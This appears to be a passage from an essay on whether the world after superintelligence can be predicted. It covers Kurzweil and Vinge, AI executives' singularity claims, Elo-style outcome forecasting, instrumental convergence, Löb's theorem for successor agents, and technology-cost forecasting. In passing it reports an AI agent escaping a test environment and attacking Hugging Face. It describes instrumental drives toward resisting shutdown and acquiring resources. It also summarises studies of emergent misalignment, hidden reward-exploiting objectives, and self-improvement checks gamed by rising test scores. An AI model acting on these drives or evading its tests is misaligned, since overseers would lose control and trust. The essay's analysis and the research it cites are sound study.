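In the *Epilogue* he gives a better, physical reason. He estimates that the universe can support about $10^{90}$ calculations per second, and even the more generous theories allow only about $10^{120}$. He speculates that a future intelligence might create or colonize other universes and so exceed any finite level, as a function does near a mathematical singularity. The comparison is loose, because ordinary exponential growth also exceeds any finite level if it continues forever.

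A finite universe rules out infinite computing power, but the limit is so distant that it hardly constrains the next few decades. Kurzweil puts the maximum for a one-kilogram computer alone at ten thousand trillion times the power of all human brains. Growth could therefore follow Moravec's curve for a long time before reaching any physical limit, so Kurzweil needs another argument to show that it will follow his own curve instead.

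### Extending the trend past human designers

When Kelly criticized his charts, Kurzweil accepted that an exponential trend can't be extended just because it has lasted. The forecaster has to show that technologies exist to support its next stage and that they will not reach their limits. This rule is sensible, but it concerns the supply of new technologies. Vinge worries about what happens when the designers are no longer human, as they were for every point on Kurzweil's charts.

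Kurzweil compares technological progress to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but we can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably. Similarly, he says, nobody can tell which company or technical standard will win, but the overall capability of information technology is predictable. A gas, like radium, is a predictable whole made of unpredictable parts. But this does not answer Vinge, because predictions from the simple gas laws depend on the molecules staying the same. If you heat hydrogen in a sealed container to several thousand degrees, each molecule splits into two atoms. Once they have all split, the pressure is twice what you would predict from a fixed number of particles.

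Kurzweil's best reply is that the process has already changed many times and the trend survived. Engineers moved from electromechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, and computing power per dollar kept rising. His theory also covers better designers, since engineers have long used computers to design computers, and under his law each generation of tools speeds up the making of the next. On this view, superhuman AI would be another step in a process that the curve already includes. Chemists can also predict what hot hydrogen will do, because they know when and how its molecules split.

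This reply shows that a change in the process does not have to end all foresight. But chemists have a tested theory of how molecules split, and Kurzweil has no comparable theory of how research speeds up when machines smarter than people do it. Past changes of hardware can't supply one, because human researchers were in charge during all of them. His exchange with Moravec adds to the problem, because whether growth stays exponential or heads towards infinity depends on how strongly knowledge raises computing power, and that relationship could easily change when AI systems take over the research.

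Kurzweil is also inconsistent about how much his law covers. In the chat with Vinge, he agreed that "by definition, we cannot describe processes whose intelligence exceeds our own", but he also predicted that superintelligences would serve unenhanced humans and would "appreciate and honor their forbears". A trend in the price of computing is not evidence for that prediction. His position would be consistent if he separated forecasts of quantities, for which he has a trend and some physical limits, from forecasts of what superintelligences will want and do, for which he has only analogies. The forecasts of quantities would still assume that the trend continues after superintelligences replace humans as the designers.

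Kurzweil and Vinge agreed that the horizon depends on the observer. Kurzweil said that people who merge with the technology will keep up with it and notice no break. Vinge recalled Moravec making the same point, but added that the transition could still be "pretty unknowable" for anyone with only human intellect. Merging would help people understand 2045 once they are living in it, but it doesn't help anyone forecast it now.

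### "We are past the event horizon"

Since 2025, the heads of AI companies have taken up the vocabulary, often with a different meaning. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He probably does not mean that the future has become unforeseeable, because he goes on to forecast it. He predicts systems that can figure out novel insights in 2026 and possibly robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and he expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He says it is hard even to imagine what we will have discovered by 2035, but he describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is much closer to Kurzweil's view than to Vinge's.

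Altman's forecast for 2026 came true. Kahn reports in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers that an unreleased model had generated, on more than 370 outstanding problems. The forecast was only for the following year, so it is a limited test of foresight, but Altman made it from what he called the far side of the horizon.

Reading the event horizon as a point of no return fits the opening better, although Altman never argues that nobody could stop the process. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point where AI begins to improve itself. Altman says that current tools help to build better AI and calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but he doesn't say that this is the horizon. The image suits the essay best because crossing an event horizon can be uneventful, and Altman's main point is that living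 through the singularity will feel manageable.

By July 2026 Altman had gone further and said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, which it describes as an unmistakable break after which progress is impossible to predict. That is almost the reverse of what Kurzweil told Kelly. The article also reports that Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent AI advances, though he did not define the word. One of those advances was an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident was unpredictable in a limited sense, because the researchers had not anticipated how the agent would pursue its task, but OpenAI was still able to shut the models down.

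Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, reply that Altman is wrong. They attribute to Vinge a precise definition of the singularity, in which self-improving machines accelerate progress until humans can no longer predict or control it. They test Altman's claim on self-improvement and on whether machines surpass human intelligence, but not on prediction. They mainly argue that a model can't change its own weights, the numbers it learns in training, while running. This would matter if recursive self-improvement meant one system rewriting itself, but in the broad sense self-improvement was already under way.

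Other executives mostly use "singularity" to refer to the speed of change. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ended a product launch in May 2026 by saying we are at "the foothills of the singularity", and told Semafor that he uses the word for the era we are in. At Stanford in June, according to Stanford GSB (2026), he said that human-level AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. Kahn also quotes the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". They based this on growth in Stripe's own business data, including a 50% rise in new sign-ups over the previous year.

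Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the image most prominently. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) published "Inside the Event Horizon", a lecture he had given at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that October, and told his readers that the early stages of the singularity had evidently begun. According to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), he warned of AI developing too fast for humans to control and said that only a few years remained to build safeguards. These are claims about speed and, to a lesser extent, about irreversibility. In the lecture, he also cited an internal Anthropic model which projects that AI could raise US economic output by nearly 50% by 2030 under certain conditions. Clark came closer to Vinge when he included threats that we cannot yet imagine in his list of dangers, alongside biological weapons and cyberweapons.

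## Predicting where a smarter mind will end up without predicting its moves

Kurzweil tried to see past the arrival of smarter minds by extending a trend. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro start from the goals those minds will have. They accept that nobody can predict each step a much smarter mind will take, but they think that someone who knows its goals can often predict where it will end up.

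### Chess ratings as forecasts

Chess players have a formula for this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and the gap between two ratings yields a forecast. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is $D$ points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, $10^{-D/400}$ is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect about one point, perhaps from two draws.

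The weaker player doesn't need to understand the stronger one's play to make this forecast. A typical middle-game position offers thirty or so legal moves, and the weaker player will often fail to name the next one. A player who could always name it would be just as strong, as in the argument about Deep Blue. Against an equal opponent, a player can make sense of most of the moves but is about as likely to lose as to win.

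*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses chess to answer the objection that a superintelligence would be "inherently unpredictable". In effect, it distinguishes predicting an agent's specific actions from predicting the result they lead to. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI theory site Arbital, calls the resulting state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As we become more confident of an agent's ability, we become less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. Vinge's strong claim does not allow for this growing confidence about the result.

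In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky describes a machine that chooses each chess move at random from your best probabilities for Kasparov's move in that position. For any single turn, you would assign the same probabilities to the machine's move as to Kasparov's, but you should expect Kasparov to win the game and the machine to play much worse. If you give a total of 2% in each position to blunders Kasparov would never make, the machine has a 55% chance of playing at least one of them over forty moves. So your probabilities leave out your knowledge that Kasparov will choose whichever move he thinks helps him win.

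So a surprising move from Kasparov should make you more confident that you will lose. A reader of the post pointed out that the opposite is true against an opponent who moves at random, because most of the surprising moves will be terrible. You can't infer much from a surprising move until you have some idea of how competent your opponent is.

Prediction of this kind also works outside games. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turn at any junction, but he is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and took different streets. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer runs a model forward from its present position. The passenger can make his prediction without knowing where the trip starts, but he needs to know that his friend wants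 him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city well enough.

The outcome is easier to predict in chess because ratings summarize many past games and the rules define winning. Nobody has a record of results against a superintelligence, so a forecaster would have to rely on a judgement of the superintelligence itself, as a passenger relies on a judgement of the driver.

If that judgement is right, self-improvement makes outcomes easier to predict. For example, a chess program evenly matched with its programmers might design a successor rated 200 Elo points higher, and each successor might do the same. The programmers can expect to score 24% against the first successor and about 1% against the fourth. With each generation they find the moves harder to guess but can predict the result more confidently. This depends on every program still playing chess to win.

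### Bostrom's tracks

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity, Bostrom applied similar reasoning to the whole future. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those superintelligences value. With advanced technology, the superintelligences could make the world conform to their values. For any set of values, some state of the world contains the most of what those values count as good. Bostrom called such states attractors and expected the world to settle into one of them. He named this the "track hypothesis" because events that start down a track would continue to its end.

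If the hypothesis is true, a forecaster can start from a fairly short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. The forecaster can put a probability on each without knowing the inventions or decisions along the way. Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew which values would prevail might not know much about the result. For example, it could be very hard to work out what a universe with as much pleasure as possible would look like, and harder still to imagine living in it. He thought posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but that people could still usefully predict much of their behaviour.

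The list is short only if superintelligences get the values that their makers intend. In 1998 Bostrom thought they would, barring a serious mistake. But in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, and that an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If so, most of the possible outcomes would be ones that nobody planned.

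The hypothesis also depends on one superintelligence winning. If many compete, they might end up in a state that none of them values, as countries do in an arms race. Bostrom suspected that there would not be several independent competitors, and said that if there were, one could predict some of their behaviour from economics. That is reasonable, but economists who study competition usually predict a range of outcomes rather than a single one.

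Bostrom's 2012 paper gives three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they chose. If they made it by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even someone who knows almost nothing about its final goal can predict some of its intermediate goals, because some are useful for nearly all final goals.

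### What most goals have in common

This last idea is called instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2016) illustrates it with a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because it can't play chess when it is off, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

Omohundro (2007) had developed the argument earlier, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, as an answer to the idea that self-improving AI must be unpredictable. He grants that it looks unpredictable at first, because someone who understands today's version may not understand the next. But he argues that self-improvement pushes very different systems towards the same design.

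An agent that can examine and rewrite itself has a reason to remove flaws such as circular preferences. If it prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, it will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Natural selection removes such flaws only in situations that actually come up, and Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours every day for a month. A self-improving system could look for its flaws in advance. According to a theorem that Omohundro adapted from economics, an agent with no such flaws acts as if it assigns every outcome a numerical utility and picks the action with the highest expected utility. We can then predict its behaviour by looking for that action.

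Omohundro infers from this that almost any such system would have four "drives" unless its goals opposed them: to use resources efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources, and find new ways of reaching its goals. If he is right, recursive self-improvement would make some behaviour more predictable, because it would remove the quirks that make systems differ.

Bostrom accepts the general idea but not all of this argument. An inconsistent agent loses only if something exploits the inconsistency, so an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker has little reason to spend effort making its beliefs perfectly coherent. Self-improving systems might therefore stop well short of Omohundro's ideal. Bostrom's own list of instrumental goals includes preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. An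 agent whose goal lies in the future will usually find these useful even if its preferences are somewhat inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized the argument about resources. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. The agent picks the best plan it can, and resources from one region let it do more in others. Extra resources never reduce its options, so it has a reason to collect them even from regions it doesn't care about, as long as it gains more than it uses up in collecting them. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later produce more than that. The agent trades with others only as long as trading gains it more than taking their resources would.

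Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are simple, and the conclusions depend almost entirely on the assumptions. The theorems show that indifference to people would not protect people from an agent of this kind. This answers critics who expected powerful AI to leave humanity alone, but the theorems can't show that real AI systems will be agents of this kind.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are selected at random and asking whether rationality then favours some choices over others. He finds that it favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or keep more options open, but he finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. This is good evidence that instrumental convergence is real but weaker than the phrase "almost any goal" suggests.

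Even when the prediction holds, it covers a very large class of actions. Bostrom stresses that a superintelligence might gather resources in ways that would not occur to us, perhaps using physical phenomena nobody has discovered. Someone could correctly predict an intermediate outcome, such as that it will seek more energy, without knowing where or how it will get that energy.

### A successor that its designer cannot simulate

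Like a human forecaster, an AI that designs a successor more capable than itself can't work out everything the successor will do, so it has to approve the design on general grounds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the requirement as trusting a future self to apply its intelligence to one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. It calls this "Vingean reflection", a name taken from a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

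Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied the problem in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, for agents that trust only what they can prove. They found that such an agent can't approve even a successor that follows exactly the same rules. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The parent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that obeys the same rule and uses the same axioms, but finds proofs much faster.
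3. It can't go through the successor's actions one by one, so it needs a general argument. The successor will do only what it has proved safe, anything these axioms prove is true, and therefore anything the successor does will be safe.
4. To use this argument, the parent has to prove that anything its own axioms prove is true.
5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, it can't do so unless the axioms contradict each other.

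Löb showed that if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can prove P. A system that could prove this implication for every statement, including "0 = 1", would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

This is surprising, because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds harmless. Löb's proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself and amounts to "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose there were a proof of S. We could then prove from the axioms that S is provable, and combining this with S would give a proof of P. So if S is provable, then P is provable. We have assumed that if P is provable, then P is true, so if S is provable, then P is true. This is S, so we have proved S. Since S is provable, P follows.

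The parent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor then has to give its own successor still weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found more elaborate constructions that avoid this loss, though each had technical defects.

Agents that trust their successors too easily have a different problem. Suppose an agent must press a button, but can do it on any day. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it now. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls this the procrastination paradox, and shows that in one logical model the simple approaches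 lead either to this mistake or to an agent that can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

Fallenstein and Soares explained in 2015 why such an unrealistic model is useful. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Such a parent would know everything its successor could deduce, so the theory can't describe a parent less capable than its successor. They doubted that real AI would base its behaviour entirely on proofs, but thought proofs were the best available model of trusting a reasoner whose conclusions one can't foresee.

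The finite resources of real computers do not remove the obstacle on their own, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found that the obstacle also affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and presents two replacements that avoid it.

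Dropping the demand for proof helps most. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would preserve their own properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the formal obstacles rule out fully certifying a successor but not recursive self-improvement in general.

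So Löb's theorem limits certainty much more than forecasting. A parent AI that is 99% confident in its successor can still build it, just as human developers release models they can't prove anything about.

### Goals that nobody knows, and goals that drift

The most serious practical objection to predicting from goals is that developers may not know what goals their system has. Chess programmers know their program's goal is to win because they wrote the test for winning. The developers of a language model train it, usually by rewarding some outputs over others, and then have to find out what they have produced. Experiments in 2025 gave this objection some support.

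Betley and colleagues reported one of them in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by recommending that AI enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers knew exactly what they had trained the model to do, but they had not expected it to behave this way on other subjects.

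A model's goal may be easier to discover after training than to foresee. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data. This is encouraging for predicting outcomes, although the teams knew there was something to find, and a goal that arose unintentionally could be messier.

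Knowing the present system's goal is also not enough if goals change between generations. Bostrom argues that an agent has a strong reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. But he allows that an agent might change its goals so that others who can inspect them will trust it in a deal, or drop part of a complicated goal if storing it takes more resources than it is worth. People also change their goals, for example when they decide to have a child whom they expect to value for its own sake.

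A system that has a reason to preserve its goal can still fail to do so. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing the goal on intact, the chance that it survives fifty generations is only about 61%, compared with 95% if each generation's chance is 99.9%. Forecasts many generations ahead therefore require goals to be passed on with a reliability that nobody has shown how to measure.

Testing each successor doesn't entirely solve this problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that proposes changes to itself and an automatic check that accepts or rejects them. The paper shows that a check which runs each candidate for a limited time can reliably pick out improvements on the test. But it also constructs a chain of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true quality falls. For example, a test might cover only the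 first hour of work, while each successor does slightly better in that hour and slightly worse afterwards. The construction proves that such drift is possible, but doesn't show how often it would happen. Developers who occasionally run a much longer test would have a chance of catching it.

A more basic doubt is whether future AI will pursue goals at all. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches. However much computing power the program gets, it will never consider protecting its off switch, because that is not a move in chess. This is correct for ordinary chess programs. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes the same point about a novice opponent, who can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows it won't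 reach out and knock the board over.

The objection is much weaker for systems that act in the wider world. An AI agent that can run programs and use the internet can choose ways around the task its developers had in mind, as the OpenAI agent did when it escaped its test environment in 2026. That doesn't mean it consistently maximizes anything, and a system could be very capable while pursuing different things in different situations. Vinge suggested in 1998 that we might not recognize a superhuman creation as an intelligence, and might mistake it for a force of nature. We then couldn't predict its behavior from its goals, though people predict some forces of nature rather well.

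### Easy calls and hard calls

The best-known recent statement of this approach is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide questions about the future into easy calls and hard calls. The hard calls include when and how superintelligence will arrive. They also include exactly what it would want, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange preferences that nobody can predict. They consider it an easy call that these would not be the preferences its makers intended, and that humanity will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

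The division is useful, but Yudkowsky and Soares's main prediction is harder to make than the chess prediction it resembles. The weaker chess player knows that the stronger one wants to win, while Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know what a superintelligence would want. Their prediction therefore requires nearly all of its plausible goals to lead to the same result for us. That depends on instrumental convergence being strong, on the system pursuing its goals consistently, and on developers failing to get close enough to the goals they intended. Each of these may be true, but thoughtful people dispute all three, and there is no record of past results to settle the matter.

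A correct prediction that an agent will achieve its goal may still leave out what people most want to know. The rules of chess define a win, and players care little which winning position they reach. Outside chess, how an agent achieves its goal can matter enormously. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an AI with the goal of curing cancer that might kidnap people to experiment on. A forecast that it would cure cancer could be correct and still omit the kidnapping.

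Knowing the goal also doesn't help much in predicting dates or growth rates. The player who is 800 points weaker can be almost certain of losing, but can't predict whether it will take twenty-five moves or sixty.

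## Why Hanson, More and Nielsen expect foresight to fade gradually

In 1998, Vinge's critics Robin Hanson, Max More and Michael Nielsen had another reason to think that people can see past the arrival of superintelligence. They thought Vinge had mistaken an ordinary difficulty for a new one. People already foresee next year better than next century, and no particular date separates what they can know from what they can't. This argument doesn't require knowing what a superintelligence wants, and it applies to dates and growth rates as well as outcomes. Hanson expected foresight to keep fading gradually once superhuman minds exist. He thought new kinds of mind might make prediction somewhat harder, but he saw no sharp horizon and wrote that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

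### What goldfish lack

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that this ranks all minds on a single scale, where none can understand another that is much higher. He thought that understanding another mind depends mainly on being able to think abstractly at all, and then on how much you know about minds in general. Unlike goldfish, humans can think abstractly, and they have language that can express almost any claim.

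Computer science makes a similar distinction between general-purpose computers and simpler machines. A pocket calculator can never run a chess program, but even the slowest general-purpose computer can run any program that the fastest one can, given enough time and memory. If human thought is general in this way, we could in principle understand a superhuman's ideas, even though it would think much faster and know much more than we do.

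The weak point is the assumption of "enough time", as it was for predicting a much faster copy of yourself. Someone who worked through Deep Blue's search by hand could understand every step and still not know its next move before it was played. Hanson's argument is mostly about explanation: he saw little reason to think that new concepts of mind could not be explained to us, and he pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers in a few years. But a forecaster needs the concepts in advance, when there may be nobody to explain them. Nielsen made the same distinction, warning that understanding something does not mean being able to predict it.

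So Hanson's argument works best against the version of Vinge's claim in which people could not even imagine the possibilities.

### Superintelligence at the speed of institutions

More's argument was about the effects of superintelligence, not its thoughts. He doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, since the world already has billions of human-level intelligences and none has worked out how to make people much smarter. His main point was that even a superintelligence that did arrive quickly would need money and the cooperation of others to change the world. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and most of the time it would have to work at the pace of slower organizations. More concluded that "even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous". He cited the precedent of computers, which businesses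 used for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work around them.

Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, gives a modern version of this argument. Jones, a Stanford economist who went to work for Anthropic after completing the paper, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days of the work instantly. The project still takes ten days, and making the AI better at the work it already does won't shorten it further. Jones expects such weak links to slow AI's effects but not prevent them. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he thinks that growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He also says that nobody knows where the automation of intelligence will lead, and that his own view will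 probably prove wrong in many respects.

More had allowed that purely intellectual progress might be less constrained than physical or organizational change, and this looked right in 2026. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. A mathematician can use a proof as soon as a computer has checked it, while a new factory needs land, permits and concrete.

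It is less clear how long institutions would act as a brake. Another commentator, the physicist Gregory Benford, argued that superhumans would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge answered that superhumans would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure. More made an exception for a world in which advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrive before superintelligence.

Continuous change can also be hard to predict. A share price usually moves in small steps, but you can't infer from that where it will be in a year. Gradual change does, however, give forecasters time to notice their errors and revise. More remarked in 1998 that a computer scientist can imagine an overnight transformation more easily than an economist can. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagreed widely in August 2026, even when they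 had an incentive to find common ground.

### Limits that hold for any intelligence

Nielsen held that a prediction only has to favour some futures over others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely, and most people would call that a useful prediction. To show that the world after superintelligence is unpredictable, Vinge would have to show that we have no grounds for favouring any future over another.

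This standard is easy to meet. Someone who gives 60% to events that happen 60% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the baseline of 0.25. Meeting the standard on questions whose outcomes superhuman minds decide would refute Vinge's strong claim, but forecasts that weak would not be much use for planning.

Nielsen suggested starting with futures that physics rules out. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is one reason to think that nobody can. Even a superintelligence that sends a question to the nearest star will therefore wait about eight and a half years for the answer. In 2011, neutrinos sent from Switzerland to Italy seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, but the physicists traced the result to a loose cable. Nielsen's second example, Heisenberg's uncertainty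 principle, also stands. It limits how sharply defined a particle's position and momentum can both be. Experiments in 2012 violated a different rule, which Heisenberg had argued for informally, about how much a measurement disturbs a particle.

Another of his examples shows how people can discover a limit without any new physics. In 1982, physicists proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Imagine a machine that correctly copies the state 0 into 00 and the state 1 into 11. A quantum system can also be in a combination of the two, which we can write as 0 + 1 if we leave out the constants. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine has to turn 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. But two separate copies of 0 + 1 would be

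$$(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11,$$

which is a different state. The proof uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. It still holds, although it forbids only perfect copies, and physicists can make imperfect ones.

Nielsen took two further limits from mathematics and computer science. One is the theorem that no algorithm can classify all topological spaces. The other concerns a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its output is easy to work out if you have the whole network. In the succinct version, you get only a short description of an enormous network. A description that labels each gate with 100 binary digits can specify about $10^{30}$ gates. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only moderately with the length of the description.

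Nielsen overstated the case when he said that this was proved for quantum computers too. The proof available in 1998 covered only ordinary deterministic computers, and nobody had ruled out a fast quantum method, or even a fast method that makes random choices. None of his examples has been overtaken, but this one was less secure than he thought.

Vinge warned that some of the barriers we consider immutable may be misconceptions, which is a good reason to separate proven limits from conjectured ones. A forecaster can treat a proven limit as nearly certain but should give a conjectured one only a probability. In 1960, for example, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that nobody could multiply two long numbers much faster than by the school method, in which the work quadruples when the numbers double in length. Within about a week, a student named Anatoly Karatsuba found a method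 in which the work only triples.

Nielsen admitted that physical and computational limits are arguably not the most interesting things to predict, and he was not sure whether we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. He suggested one reason for hope. Superintelligent machines might not take over every area of life, just as the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. In areas that the machines left alone, people would be as predictable as they are now.

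### Measuring the fog

Hanson's fog was a metaphor, but economists have since measured something like it for technology. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount $\mu$, the trend, plus a random shock whose typical size is $K$, the volatility. If $K$ is 0.2, a typical shock moves the cost by about 20%. The shocks are permanent, so one that raises the cost this year also raises it in all later years.

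A forecaster who has $m$ years of data averages the yearly changes to estimate the trend and then extends it. After $t$ years the forecast will be wrong for two reasons:

1. New shocks have accumulated. They are independent, so their variances add up to $K^2t$.
2. The estimate of the trend was slightly off. An average of $m$ shocks has a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after $t$ years it contributes $K^2t^2/m$.

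Together these give

$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right).$$

The table shows the result for $K = 0.2$ and $m = 10$. The typical error is one standard deviation, converted from logarithms to a ratio. An error of 2.4 means that the true cost will be within a factor of 2.4 of the forecast about two thirds of the time.

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from misjudged trend | Typical error (factor) | Typical error if shocks persist (factor) |
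|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

The error widens steadily, with no break at any date. New shocks contribute most to it for about the first $m$ years, and the misjudged trend contributes most after that.

A forecast with a wide error can still be useful. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year, with a volatility of 0.24. Someone with ten years of this data would predict that the cost will fall to about 1/150 of its current level over the next ten years, with a typical error of a factor of three. They would not know whether it will fall to 1/50 or 1/450, but would still know that transistors are about to become far cheaper.

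A forecast that the cost will stay the same has an average squared error of $K^2t + \mu^2t^2$ after $t$ years. Extending the trend does better whenever $\mu^2$ is larger than $K^2/m$, regardless of the number of years. With the values in the table, any technology that improves by more than about 6% a year meets this condition. If the model is right, trend forecasts for such a technology keep getting worse with distance but never become as bad as assuming no change, so there is no prediction horizon relative to that baseline.

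Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including beer, polystyrene and computer memory. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, looking up to twenty years ahead and using only the five most recent yearly changes at each date. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, probably because shocks tend to come in runs, while the formula assumes they are independent. The last column of the table uses their correction for these runs.

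The model also assumes that trend and volatility stay constant, and that all technologies follow the same kind of random process. The test covered only technologies that had clearly improved over the whole period. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to exclude nuclear power.

A newer method from the same group shows that a vague forecast can still rule out a lot. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) give a 90% chance that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, a sixteenfold range. But their median of about 85 is high enough for them to conclude that even the most aggressive scenarios from the main climate and energy bodies are too pessimistic about solar.

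Across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, volatility was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so faster progress was harder to forecast. A technology that doubles in performance every year would have a volatility of about 0.55. A forecast based on ten years of its data would predict a thousandfold improvement over the next ten, and would typically be off by a factor of eleven or twelve. AI could therefore become harder to forecast simply by improving faster.

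### When the process itself changes

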